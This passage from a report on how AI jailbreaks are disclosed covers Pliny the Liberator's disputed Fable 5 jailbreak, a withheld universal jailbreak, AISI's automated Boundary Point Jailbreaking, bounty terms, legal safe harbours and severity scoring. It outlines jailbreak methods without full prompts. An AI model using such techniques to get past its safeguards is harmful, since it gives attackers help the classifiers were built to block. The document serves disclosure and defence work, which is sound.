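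GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent. Diario TI adds that AISI had not expected any public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026.

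A mistake in a router's settings made the network easier to attack than AISI had intended. The models could reach internal servers from their starting machine, so the test gives little evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' protections for passwords, and no security team was watching. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. But Help Net Security notes that AISI thought larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

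AISI says the results do not reflect performance with safeguards active, as in public use. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports OpenAI's statement that the public GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that users must pass a separate check to get its cyber functions. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as also counting safeguards and monitoring among the barriers between a test result and a real attack.

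AISI established, at least in part, how strong those barriers are for Sol. In late November its blog had no comparable finding for GPT-6 Astra or any other autumn flagship, and neither Astra report includes one. AISI may have tested those safeguards privately, and developers may have summarised the results in their system cards, as OpenAI did in July. The strength of the safeguards matters more for the Astra models than it did for Sol, because anyone who found a universal jailbreak could use a model that is much better at carrying out attacks.

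Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, estimates that open-weight models will reach this level of ability during 2027. Anyone who runs such a model without safety classifiers will have roughly the capabilities AISI tested.

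## Pliny the Liberator, June and July 2026: publishing at once, then withholding

AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol by agreement with OpenAI and told the company what it found. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, works on his own and usually posts a jailbreak on the day a new model comes out. In June 2026, he claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 a day after its release. Six weeks later, he announced a jailbreak that he described as universal but did not publish it.

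In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny said that he enjoys discovering new kinds of attack. He has also said that he wants people to see what current models can do, and that he considers guardrails largely futile. Someone who believes that has little reason to give a developer time to fix a weakness before publishing it. But he told VentureBeat that some of the hardest models to jailbreak were those with strict content filters that wipe the whole conversation. His dispute with Anthropic was largely about whether he had got past such a filter.

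### The June claim and Anthropic's reply

On 10 June Pliny wrote on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he said he had used several AI agents to prompt the model and had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. He posted several screenshots and a text he presented as Fable 5's system prompt, with instructions on the model's personality and tone, and on when to refuse or hand over to a weaker model.

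Anthropic told SecurityWeek that none of this demonstrated a jailbreak. It had examined Pliny's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them. Opus 4.8, which answers flagged requests in place of Fable 5, or another model in Pliny's set-up may have written them. If Opus 4.8 did, the classifier had worked as intended, but any dangerous answers would still be a problem.

The remaining examples did come from Fable 5, but Anthropic said they contained only general, publicly available information.

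Anthropic also said that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers in place. This is true, but if Pliny could read an answer from Fable 5, the classifiers had let it through, either because they correctly judged it harmless or because they missed something dangerous. Anthropic's argument about the classifiers therefore depends on its claim that the answers were harmless.

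Finally, Anthropic reviewed recent use of the model more widely and reported no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past its safeguards.

Part of the disagreement is over what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic says a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The broader MLCommons definition does not require a dangerous answer, and Pliny may well have met it, since refusal training is also a safeguard. Anthropic itself used looser language three weeks later, when it called Amazon's technique a bypass while arguing that it gave attackers nothing new.

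### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could most easily have checked whether the answers were harmless. A chemist or security specialist could have compared legible screenshots with textbooks and public websites, but no such expert appears to have published a review.

It was much harder to tell which model had written an answer. Anthropic has records of its users' conversations, but the public had only screenshots, which anyone can crop or edit. An uncut recording of a session would have been better evidence, because it would have shown any notice that Opus 4.8 had taken over.

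Only Anthropic could review its customers' use of the model. The company did not tell SecurityWeek how many conversations it examined or how it searched them. If it relied on the same classifiers, the review would have missed whatever they missed the first time.

VPN Central reports that Anthropic had not confirmed the system prompt was authentic. A model asked for its instructions can generate a convincing fake, so a careful tester would check whether several new conversations produce the same wording. Even an authentic prompt would not have shown that Pliny got past the classifiers.

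Other researchers could also have tried to repeat the jailbreak, but SecurityWeek mentions only the screenshots and the alleged system prompt, neither of which gives a method they could follow. They also had only two days before the export order took Fable 5 offline. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* says that such disputes offer little reproducible evidence on either side, and that people believe whichever side they find more credible.

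*Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the widely read security blog Schneier on Security, had already stated flatly that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, from 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that collects reports of AI flaws, claimed 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. 0DIN also offers a tool for this kind of testing, so it has a commercial interest in the result. If its counts are right, Fable 5 had gaps, but far fewer than the models before it. The counts may slightly overstate the difference, because the shutdown cut short 0DIN's testing of Fable 5.

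The detailed accounts of that week trace the export order to Amazon's report, but 0DIN wrote that Pliny's post led to it. Some people believed that one hacker's post had made a flagship model unavailable to everybody, which may help explain what Pliny did next.

### The July claim

On 24 July, the date on Anthropic's system card for its new model Claude Opus 5, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak. He said it worked on every flagship he had tried, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable. He withheld the technique for a disclosure period, citing the political climate and the fear that governments would ban models.

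Researchers usually withhold a flaw to keep it from attackers. Pliny was worried that governments would ban the models and deprive ordinary users of them, a concern consistent with his low opinion of guardrails. But secrecy offers limited protection against a ban, as Amazon's private report had shown in June. Officials who hear of a working jailbreak for every flagship but cannot examine it might also be more alarmed than if they could read it and find it weak.

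No public account appears to identify a developer that Pliny briefed or the intended length of the disclosure period. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have confirmed the jailbreak or announced a fix, and Pliny does not appear to have published it since. He may have told both companies in July, and they may have dealt with it quietly.

Other tests give only a rough idea of how plausible the claim is. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain, whether they combined techniques at random or let an expert choose the combinations. They found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same methods. But they searched only combinations of techniques in their collection, so they could have missed a jailbreak that uses a new technique. AISI did find universal jailbreaks for Sol before its release, using inside information that Pliny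 presumably lacked.

AISI has also shown that one method can defeat the filters of more than one company. Its Boundary Point Jailbreaking automatically develops universal jailbreaks, using only information about whether the system blocked each input. It succeeded against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which human attackers had fully defeated only once in more than 3,700 hours of attempts. The method searches for a new attack on each system, however, so these results do not show that a single technique would work on all of them unchanged.

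Pliny's claim is therefore easiest to believe for Sol. It is harder to believe for Fable 5, because Anthropic's bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak and because, as in June, an apparent success against Fable 5 may be an answer from Opus 4.8.

### What publishing and withholding cost

A public claim gets a developer's attention but does not necessarily get the problem fixed. Anthropic reviewed its records and answered Pliny's June post, but its reply was a rebuttal, and it announced no change to its safeguards in response. By contrast, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use coded text, says its team reported privately to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again on 20 May and received no meaningful feedback. The team then wrote to individual Anthropic researchers, one of whom promised to pass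 the report on. OpenAI, which received its report on 20 May, replied within days.

Publication also warns businesses that rely on a model's refusals, and it lets other people test the claim if it includes the method or enough detail to reconstruct it. Pliny's June post seems to have included neither, so it did much of the political damage of publication without letting anyone establish whether the claim was true.

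The main risk of publishing a full method is that attackers can copy it, often before the developer has a fix. Publication can also raise a jailbreak's severity rating. But publishing a weak jailbreak that yields only textbook chemistry does almost no harm, so the case for secrecy depends on how much the jailbreak unblocks.

Withholding the details keeps a working method from attackers, but it also prevents defenders from using the information. After 24 July, a company that had built a product on Sol or Opus 5 knew that a jailbreak might exist but could not test for it. Outsiders could not tell whether Pliny had a powerful technique, a narrow one that he had overestimated, or nothing new. A false claim of this kind is also easy to make, because no one can disprove it while the details stay secret.

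Researchers can withhold the dangerous details of a weakness and still let some people check the results. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built around language models, divides its evidence into two sets. The public set contains edited prompts and the scoring rules. The restricted set, which contains full transcripts and the name of the provider behind each result, goes to the affected providers and, in confidence, to reviewers at scientific venues. The reviewers can then verify the results, although the public does not learn which company's model failed.

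*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how guardrails hold up over long conversations, also omits its exact prompts, but other researchers can get them on request. Its author told no developer beforehand, reasoning that the techniques were already widely known. That is reasonable for a general type of attack, but less so when a particular wording works on a particular model, because the developer may not have noticed it, as may have happened with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

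Pliny could have done some of this in July. A safety institute could have run his technique and confirmed in one sentence that it worked. He could also have published each model's success rate on a public set of test requests, with the number of attempts. Or he could have posted a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the jailbreak, to prove later that he had that exact text on 24 July. A hash doesn't show that a jailbreak works, but it prevents someone from substituting a better one afterwards.

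### One technique, several developers

Pliny named models from two companies and implied there were more. A researcher in this position has to decide whom to tell, in what order, and what to do if the developers respond at different speeds.

Barton-Cooper, who wrote with Gleave about jailbreak disclosure, had faced the same problem a year earlier and describes it in *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*. In September 2025 Barton-Cooper was generating training data for systems that detect misbehaving AI agents, and realised that one of the prompts could serve as a jailbreak. Making it work reliably on one model took two or three hours. About three days later Barton-Cooper had confirmed that it worked unchanged on three of four frontier models.

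That month, Barton-Cooper began telling developers about the weakness through official channels, or informal ones where no official channel existed. The developers' procedures differed widely, and some had restrictive terms that made it hard to coordinate with several developers at once. Some companies fixed the weakness, while others kept releasing new frontier models without addressing it. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak in autumn 2025, and later Grok models were much more resistant, but Barton-Cooper could not confirm that their developer had acted on the report.

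Barton-Cooper eventually published success rates for 23 models from seven companies and described the technique only in outline. The full prompt remains private, but the affected companies can have it, and safety institutes can apply for a more detailed report. The success rates show readers which companies still have the problem, which puts pressure on them. Barton-Cooper acknowledges that the same figures show attackers which models to try.

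Pliny independently developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.2 that presented harmful requests in a similar way to Barton-Cooper's, and posted it slightly after Barton-Cooper's discovery. Barton-Cooper had kept his prompt out of circulation, but this could not stop someone else from having the same idea.

A finder who tells one developer at a time keeps the group who know small, but leaves the other companies' models exposed for longer. Telling every company on the same day shortens that exposure but makes a leak more likely. Suppose each company that receives the text has a 2 percent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 4 percent with two recipients (1 − 0.98²), 13 percent with seven and 33 percent with twenty. Twenty recipients is realistic if the finder also tells other companies that host an open-weight model. The 2 percent is invented, but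 the chance of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients at any plausible rate.

It makes sense to first tell the developers whose models could do the most harm and who run those models on their own servers, because they can act at once. For Pliny's jailbreak, that would have meant telling Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day. The finder can give other companies a description first, and send the jailbreak text only to those that show they can use it.

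If one company fixes the problem early, this usually endangers the others less than it would with ordinary software. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw a patch repaired, then look for it in a competitor's product. But when a developer changes a classifier on its own servers, outsiders notice only that some requests no longer work. The developer can therefore install its fix immediately, as long as it does not announce which technique it has blocked. Afterwards it has less reason to keep quiet, and might even want customers to know that a rival's model is still vulnerable.

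Once the text has leaked and is circulating, further secrecy mainly keeps defenders uninformed. The finder should then send it to every developer that doesn't have it yet and warn users, even if no fix exists.

### What a neutral coordinator does

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that organisations do not, by default, pass on the reports they receive. A person who finds a flaw in many models must therefore report it to each company. AI researchers had repeatedly asked Longpre, Zhu and colleagues where to report such flaws, and the answer was usually several places, each with its own form.

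A coordinator can take over much of this work. It receives one report, works out which companies the flaw affects, sends them the details, and negotiates a publication date. If a company ignores the finder, the coordinator can try its own contacts there. It can also publicly confirm that a report exists without revealing the technique. Such a confirmation would have answered the most basic question about Pliny's July claim.

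CERT/CC does this for ordinary software, and normally publishes 45 days after a report, whether or not the vendors have a fix. In April 2025 it also published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its form covers any company's systems and accepts anonymous reports, as only three of the 12 systems in the survey do. But the form has 13 required fields, compared with four on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, and Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers know about coordinators.

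Cases with many companies are hard to keep track of, because one may have finished its fix before another has opened the report. Allen Householder of CERT/CC designed a protocol called Vultron for this purpose and published it in 2022. It follows three matters separately:

- how far each participant has got with the report: whether it has received it, accepted it as valid, put it off or closed it
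- whether the participants have agreed on an embargo, a period in which they all keep the flaw secret, and whether anyone has proposed changing it
- the state of the flaw itself: whether the vendor knows, a fix is ready, users have the fix, the public knows, a working attack is public, and attackers are using it

Under Vultron, participants should end an embargo early if the flaw becomes public or attacks begin, so that a leak at one company doesn't oblige the others to stay silent. The protocol is an imperfect fit for jailbreaks because it treats a fix as either ready or not. A developer that has blocked 99 percent of attempts with one wording, but hasn't measured others, could truthfully give either answer. A coordinator would have to agree with developers in advance on which test and success rate count as a fix.

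FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built, can turn a single form into a standardised report and send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. Two of its designers work at CERT, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also took part in its development. The system could spare someone like Barton-Cooper much of the repeated paperwork, but somebody would still have to get the companies to agree on a date.

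Pliny might not have used a coordinator. CERT/CC is part of an institute that the US Department of Defense funds, and he had withheld his jailbreak because he feared what governments would do.

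## Where to report a model weakness and what protects the reporter

Someone who wants to report a weakness to the developer, rather than post it on X as Pliny did, first has to work out where to send it. Anthropic and OpenAI each run several reporting programmes with different rules, and some do not accept jailbreaks.

### Which programmes pay for jailbreaks

The largest rewards are for universal jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new one that gets past the company's Constitutional Classifiers. Researchers have to apply, and those Anthropic accepts get a list of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of its latest model with the live classifiers running. Anthropic pays more for jailbreaks that produce more detailed and accurate answers.

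OpenAI (2026) has a similar private programme. On 9 July, the day it publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, it made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. For the previous round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions in a new chat without triggering moderation.

Rewards for universal jailbreaks have risen quickly. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024, then raised the maximum to $25,000 for tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. This may be because universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or because the companies fear them more as their models improve.

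Most participants earn nothing. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an earlier contest in which 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Four teams shared $55,000, an average of about $160 per participant. Only one team passed all eight levels with a clearly universal jailbreak.

Since bringing Fable 5 back in July, Anthropic has invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks for cyberattacks through a dedicated HackerOne channel. Its announcement mentions neither a reward nor confidentiality terms, but it lists what the classifiers are supposed to block, which helps researchers judge whether a result is worth reporting. Malware is always forbidden. Writing exploits and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss are both high-risk. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk,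 and the classifiers block much of it only as a safety margin. By this list, Amazon's June report contained a low-risk result, finding the known flaws, and a high-risk one, writing the exploit.

Anthropic and OpenAI exclude jailbreaks from their general bug bounties. Anthropic's security bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code, and the company asks people to report jailbreaks by email instead. OpenAI makes the same division because it says model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It takes reports of these problems through a feedback form and does not pay for them.

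OpenAI added a public safety bounty in March 2026, mainly for attacks that hijack AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). To qualify, a hijacking must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope here too, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy. Google's AI bounty accepts three of the company's four categories of prompt attack and sends content violations to other channels, according to Longpre and colleagues.

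| Programme | Does it accept jailbreaks? | Reward for a jailbreak | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal ones only, by application | Up to $35,000 | Nothing about the jailbreak without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 programme | Yes, for cyberattacks | None announced | No terms announced |
| Anthropic, security bounty | No, they go to an e-mail address | None | Details of software flaws, after written confirmation |
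| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal ones only, by application | $50,000, less for partial success | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | No, with rare exceptions | Case by case | Same basic rules as the security bounty |
| OpenAI, security bounty | No, they go to a feedback form | None, with rare exceptions for academic research | Details, once OpenAI authorises it |
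| Google, AI bounty | Content violations go elsewhere | None for content violations | Publication is possible |

The companies have a good reason to exclude most jailbreaks from their bounties. OpenAI gives the example of a jailbreak that makes the model use rude language or repeat what any search engine would find, and paying for those would overwhelm its staff with reports. But the exclusion also covers more serious findings. There is no obvious bounty for a narrow jailbreak that gets a dangerous chemistry answer out of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a security company that finds one can earn more from the publicity.

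Someone who finds a weakness can also report it to a third party such as Mozilla's 0DIN, which accepts reports on many companies' models. This is a reasonable alternative for anyone who doesn't know which developer is responsible or doesn't trust that developer.

### What a finder gives up in return

Anyone who joins one of the biology bounties must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's consent to reveal anything else, including jailbreaks it has already fixed. OpenAI's agreement for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

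The security bounties are less strict. OpenAI asks researchers to keep the details confidential until its security team allows publication, and aims to give permission within 90 days. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have the company's written confirmation. Its policy refers them to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines and sets no time limit of its own.

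When Anthropic finds a flaw in another company's systems, it sets that company a fixed deadline, but its policy sets no comparable deadline for flaws that outsiders report in Anthropic's own systems.

It is easy to defend withholding the text of a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, but harder to defend withholding the fact that someone found one in March and that it no longer worked in June. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that, while customers and governments would learn something about how well the safeguards hold up.

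### Contracts, criminal law and safe harbours

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from bypassing safeguards without permission. The most likely consequence by far of looking for jailbreaks on an ordinary account is therefore losing the account. None of the finders in the five cases appears to have been sued over a jailbreak.

Criminal prosecution is a more remote risk, but the law is vague. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people who are allowed to use a system do not break one of the Act's main provisions merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. That helps a researcher who types prompts into her own account, but the court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not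 to prosecute good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and because it was written for security flaws, a prosecutor could argue that it does not cover getting a chatbot to give a forbidden answer.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent technical barriers around copyrighted works, but security researchers have an exemption. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a new exemption for research on harmful and biased AI outputs, partly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over access rather than from the copyright rule. Britain's Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a specific defence for security researchers.

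A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Existing promises are narrower. In its security policy, Anthropic rules out legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the policy, but it does not promise to leave their accounts open. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, so it is also unclear whether its safe harbour protects people who look for them.

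Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and the bounty's rules both require researchers to comply with all applicable laws. Researchers most need the safe harbour when a test's legality is in doubt, but that same doubt makes it unclear whether the safe harbour applies.

OpenAI states more clearly that its safe harbour covers research on model issues, even though it pays no bounty for them. Researchers must still follow the rest of the policy, which includes keeping findings confidential until OpenAI authorises their release. A company that publishes a jailbreak the day after a model comes out, as NeuralTrust and SPLX did with GPT-5, would probably lose this protection.

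One company's promise does not cover tests on another company's model. Someone who tries the same prompt on hosted models from four developers needs permission from all four. However, Anthropic says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations.

Developers cannot waive criminal law either. This matters most for sexual images of children, real or synthetic, because even possessing them as evidence may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed include a warning for researchers about this. Someone who finds such material should not attach it to a bug report. Google sends these cases to its channel for illegal content.

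### Proposals for a common system

Most of these difficulties start with deciding whether a report describes a flaw. Cattell and colleagues tried to solve this in 2024 with a procedure they call Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. The developer first states in an extended model card what the model is for and what it should not do. A finder can then report any behaviour that falls outside that description. If people commonly use the model in ways the developer didn't foresee, those uses become part of the scope. Software checks whether the reported behaviour recurs, and an independent panel decides disputes.

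The panel is the most useful part of the proposal. Cattell and colleagues point out that without one, a developer can reject a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody outside the company can verify, and a finder can make an ordinary error look like a scandal. Pliny's dispute with Anthropic in June had both problems. A panel could have settled it if Anthropic had agreed to share its records of the conversations. Even with a panel, the developer would still write the first description of the scope and could make it conveniently vague.

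An older case suggests why the CVE catalogue of software flaws cannot track weaknesses in AI models. The security company Skylight Cyber found a way to get past Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about the weakness, but it never received a CVE number. Cattell and colleagues planned a practical trial of their procedure.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a proposal led by Longpre, focuses on the people who report flaws. It recommends that researchers use a standard report and follow common rules of engagement. It also calls for developers to accept reports of a broad range of flaws and offer researchers legal protection, and for a system to pass reports between companies.

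FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, is an attempt to build that system. Its form starts with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual material about children. The answers determine which questions follow. Finders who answer yes to the third get directions to the proper authorities and cannot submit the report in the usual way. Others must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. Finders who worry about leaks can generate the report on their own computer and choose who gets it.

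The designers had to balance what finders will tolerate against what developers need. Developers told them that a model's name is not enough to reproduce a flaw, and that they also want the version, the location, and whether the finder used the website, a direct connection or another company's product. Most existing forms ask only for the name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first.

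The published trial results are limited. Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, and some security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. These researchers found some terms ambiguous and wanted an "unknown" option for some answers, and the designers fixed both problems. This suggests that people can use the form. It is still unclear whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes, and Longpre and colleagues leave that question to future work.

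### Why a fixed deadline fits jailbreaks badly

There is decent evidence that publishing flaws in ordinary software makes vendors act. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to estimate that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The study did not randomly assign flaws to early or late disclosure, so other differences between the flaws may explain part of the effect. But Project Zero's experience with its 90-day deadline supports the same conclusion.

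A deadline puts pressure on a vendor only if the finder keeps to it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still withholding some serious flaws after its own 90-day deadline. Anthropic gave those responsible for the software another 30 days. It is shortening the deadline for new reports because it increasingly sees different AI models find the same flaw, which makes long secrecy less useful.

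This reasoning applies to jailbreaks too, since Pliny and Barton-Cooper independently found similar ones within a short time. Fixes can also be quick. Anthropic had a classifier against Amazon's technique less than three weeks after the export order. A 30-day deadline for blocking a known wording may therefore be reasonable, at least for a large developer.

Deciding what would meet the deadline is hard because blocking one wording leaves others unblocked. The developer may also have to choose between a filter that leaves gaps and one that blocks many harmless requests. If it has only 30 days, it may choose the second to show that it has done something.

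Anthropic already agrees a separate timetable with the vendor for software flaws that a patch cannot close, either because the fix requires changing an internet standard or because the software is hard to update. Many jailbreaks are more like these cases than a faulty line of code. A negotiated timetable is more realistic for them, but it brings back the old problem that a slow company can keep negotiating.

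A fix may also disappear when the developer releases its next model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods, but gives no results for those tests. Such testing is the right precaution, and the DeepSeek case shows what can happen without it. A finder who has agreed not to disclose even fixed jailbreaks could not warn the public if one started working again.

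Outsiders who want to check a fix need permission for that test as much as for the first, because retrying an old jailbreak is itself an attempt to bypass the safeguards.

### Official routes

Governments also collect reports, but in the US, Britain and the EU, any duty to report a model's failures falls on companies.

In the US, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearinghouse where several agencies share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part. An executive order instructs federal agencies and does not by itself oblige private researchers to report anything. It is unclear whether the clearinghouse handles jailbreaks or only the software flaws that models find. Someone who finds a weakness can also report it to the cybersecurity agency CISA, which accepts reports about any company's system. CISA's form has 18 to 20 required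 fields, more than any other form that Longpre and colleagues surveyed.

In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI discuss how developers could adapt vulnerability disclosure and bounties to weaknesses in AI safeguards. Their advice is not binding and gives researchers no legal protection, but it could help them persuade a developer that a jailbreak should go through a proper reporting process.

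The EU has binding rules, but they mostly concern harm that has already happened. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, and Article 55 places a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A serious incident involves harm such as a death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that a researcher finds in a test normally does not qualify. If an attacker later uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer may have to report the incident, but the researcher still has no duty to do so.

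According to Cattell and colleagues, two other EU laws require coordinated disclosure processes. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software manufacturers, and the NIS 2 directive applies to operators of critical infrastructure. These laws make it easier to report a flaw in the software around a model, but it is less clear how far they cover weaknesses in the model's own refusals.

FLARE-AI does not replace any of these duties. Its designers describe it as a coordination tool, and it does not produce reports in the format a particular regulator requires.

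### One report from discovery to publication

Suppose a doctoral student is using a hosted flagship model to review her own code. She rephrases a request that the model had refused, and it writes a working exploit for a flaw in her program.

She first has to decide whether to stop after one example, which is enough to show that something went wrong. In its rules, Anthropic asks researchers to go no further than they need to prove a vulnerability. But one example gives little indication of how serious the problem is. A few dozen attempts on flaws she has planted herself would give a rough success rate without endangering anyone, but would also make the developer more likely to close her account. A good compromise is to make a few more attempts and record the failures, the model version and how she connected to it. If the developer offers authorised access for testing, she should ask for it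 before doing more.

She should then find out whether a weaker model can do the same. The comparison might prevent needless alarm, as Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report suggest. If she used another company's hosted model, she would be bound by that company's terms too. She can avoid that by running an open-weight model on her university's computers. If that model writes the same exploit without any jailbreak, her finding is probably minor.

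Next she chooses where to report it. A private bounty may pay well and give her safe access to the model, but the agreement could prevent her from writing about the result in her thesis. An open channel may pay nothing but, depending on its terms, leave her free to publish. For a student, the right to publish is probably worth more than a small chance of a reward, though a consultant who makes a living from bounties might reasonably choose the private bounty. Either of them should read the agreement before sending the prompt, because the terms will be harder to negotiate afterwards.

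If she distrusts the developer, she can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC instead. She could also publish at once, which might be justified if attackers were already using the technique and customers needed a warning. But nobody seems to be using it, so she writes to the developer first. She describes the technique, gives the success rate and proposes a public statement in 30 days. She offers to send the full prompt once the company confirms who will receive it.

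If the developer does not reply, the student could seek an outside coordinator after 15 days. Under its new policy, Anthropic will try to do the same when a software maintainer has not answered its first report. She could also tell a government, but she would then have less influence over what happens, and a contained finding like hers hardly requires it. Telling a safety institute early would make more sense if the technique unblocked help with attacks on power grids.

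Suppose the company says on day 20 that it has fixed the problem. She asks for written permission to test this. Her original wording now fails 300 times in a row, but a paraphrase works in 12 of 100 attempts. She and the company could reasonably disagree about whether blocking the original wording counts as a fix. They would have avoided this dispute by agreeing at the start which paraphrases to test and how many successes to tolerate.

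Thirty days after reporting a jailbreak, a researcher can disclose the problem without publishing the full details. She can announce that she reported a jailbreak for this model, that the developer has blocked the original wording, and that a variant still works some of the time. This warns customers and keeps pressure on the developer, but it also tells attackers that there is something to look for. Waiting longer would avoid alerting them, and a short extension is reasonable if the developer has a specific improvement under way, but less reasonable if it only asks for more time.

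Once the variant stops working, she can publish the general technique and her measurements. Publishing the full prompt would let other researchers repeat her test exactly, but the prompt might also work on another company's model. She could instead share it privately with researchers who want to check her results.

The researcher keeps a copy of the prompt and, with permission, tries it on the developer's next model. If it works again, the company needs much less notice than it did the first time, because it has known about the jailbreak since her first report.

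## Rating the severity of a jailbreak

How quickly a developer should act on a report depends on how serious the jailbreak is, but in June 2026 Amazon, Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to measure severity. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it wrote that developers had no standard for choosing which findings to work on first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. In early July it published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS).

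Recording only whether someone has jailbroken a model would not help much, because most models have been jailbroken. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article from July, describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. Even if the proof is right, an official can't use it to judge how much an attacker could do with a particular jailbreak.

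### Why CVSS does not fit

CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for ordinary software flaws, scores a specific flaw in a known component. Oracle lists Log4Shell, a flaw in versions 2.0 to 2.14.1 of the Log4j logging software, with a base score of 10.0. An attacker needs only a network connection, not a password, to take over the program. The score does not change as attackers' other tools improve.

A jailbreak has no comparable list of versions. The developer can change a classifier on any day, and the same wording may work on one attempt and fail on the next. CVSS also gives a base score of 0 to a flaw that does not harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Applied literally, the formula could give a 0 to a jailbreak that gets a model to write a working exploit, because the harm comes later and to somebody else's computers.

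Even for ordinary flaws, CVSS is a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research showing that companies relying on CVSS severity alone do no better than if they picked flaws at random. It also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal repair deadlines on CVSS, partly because the score does not show whether attackers are using a flaw. A single number for jailbreaks could mislead in the same way.

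### The draft CJS scale

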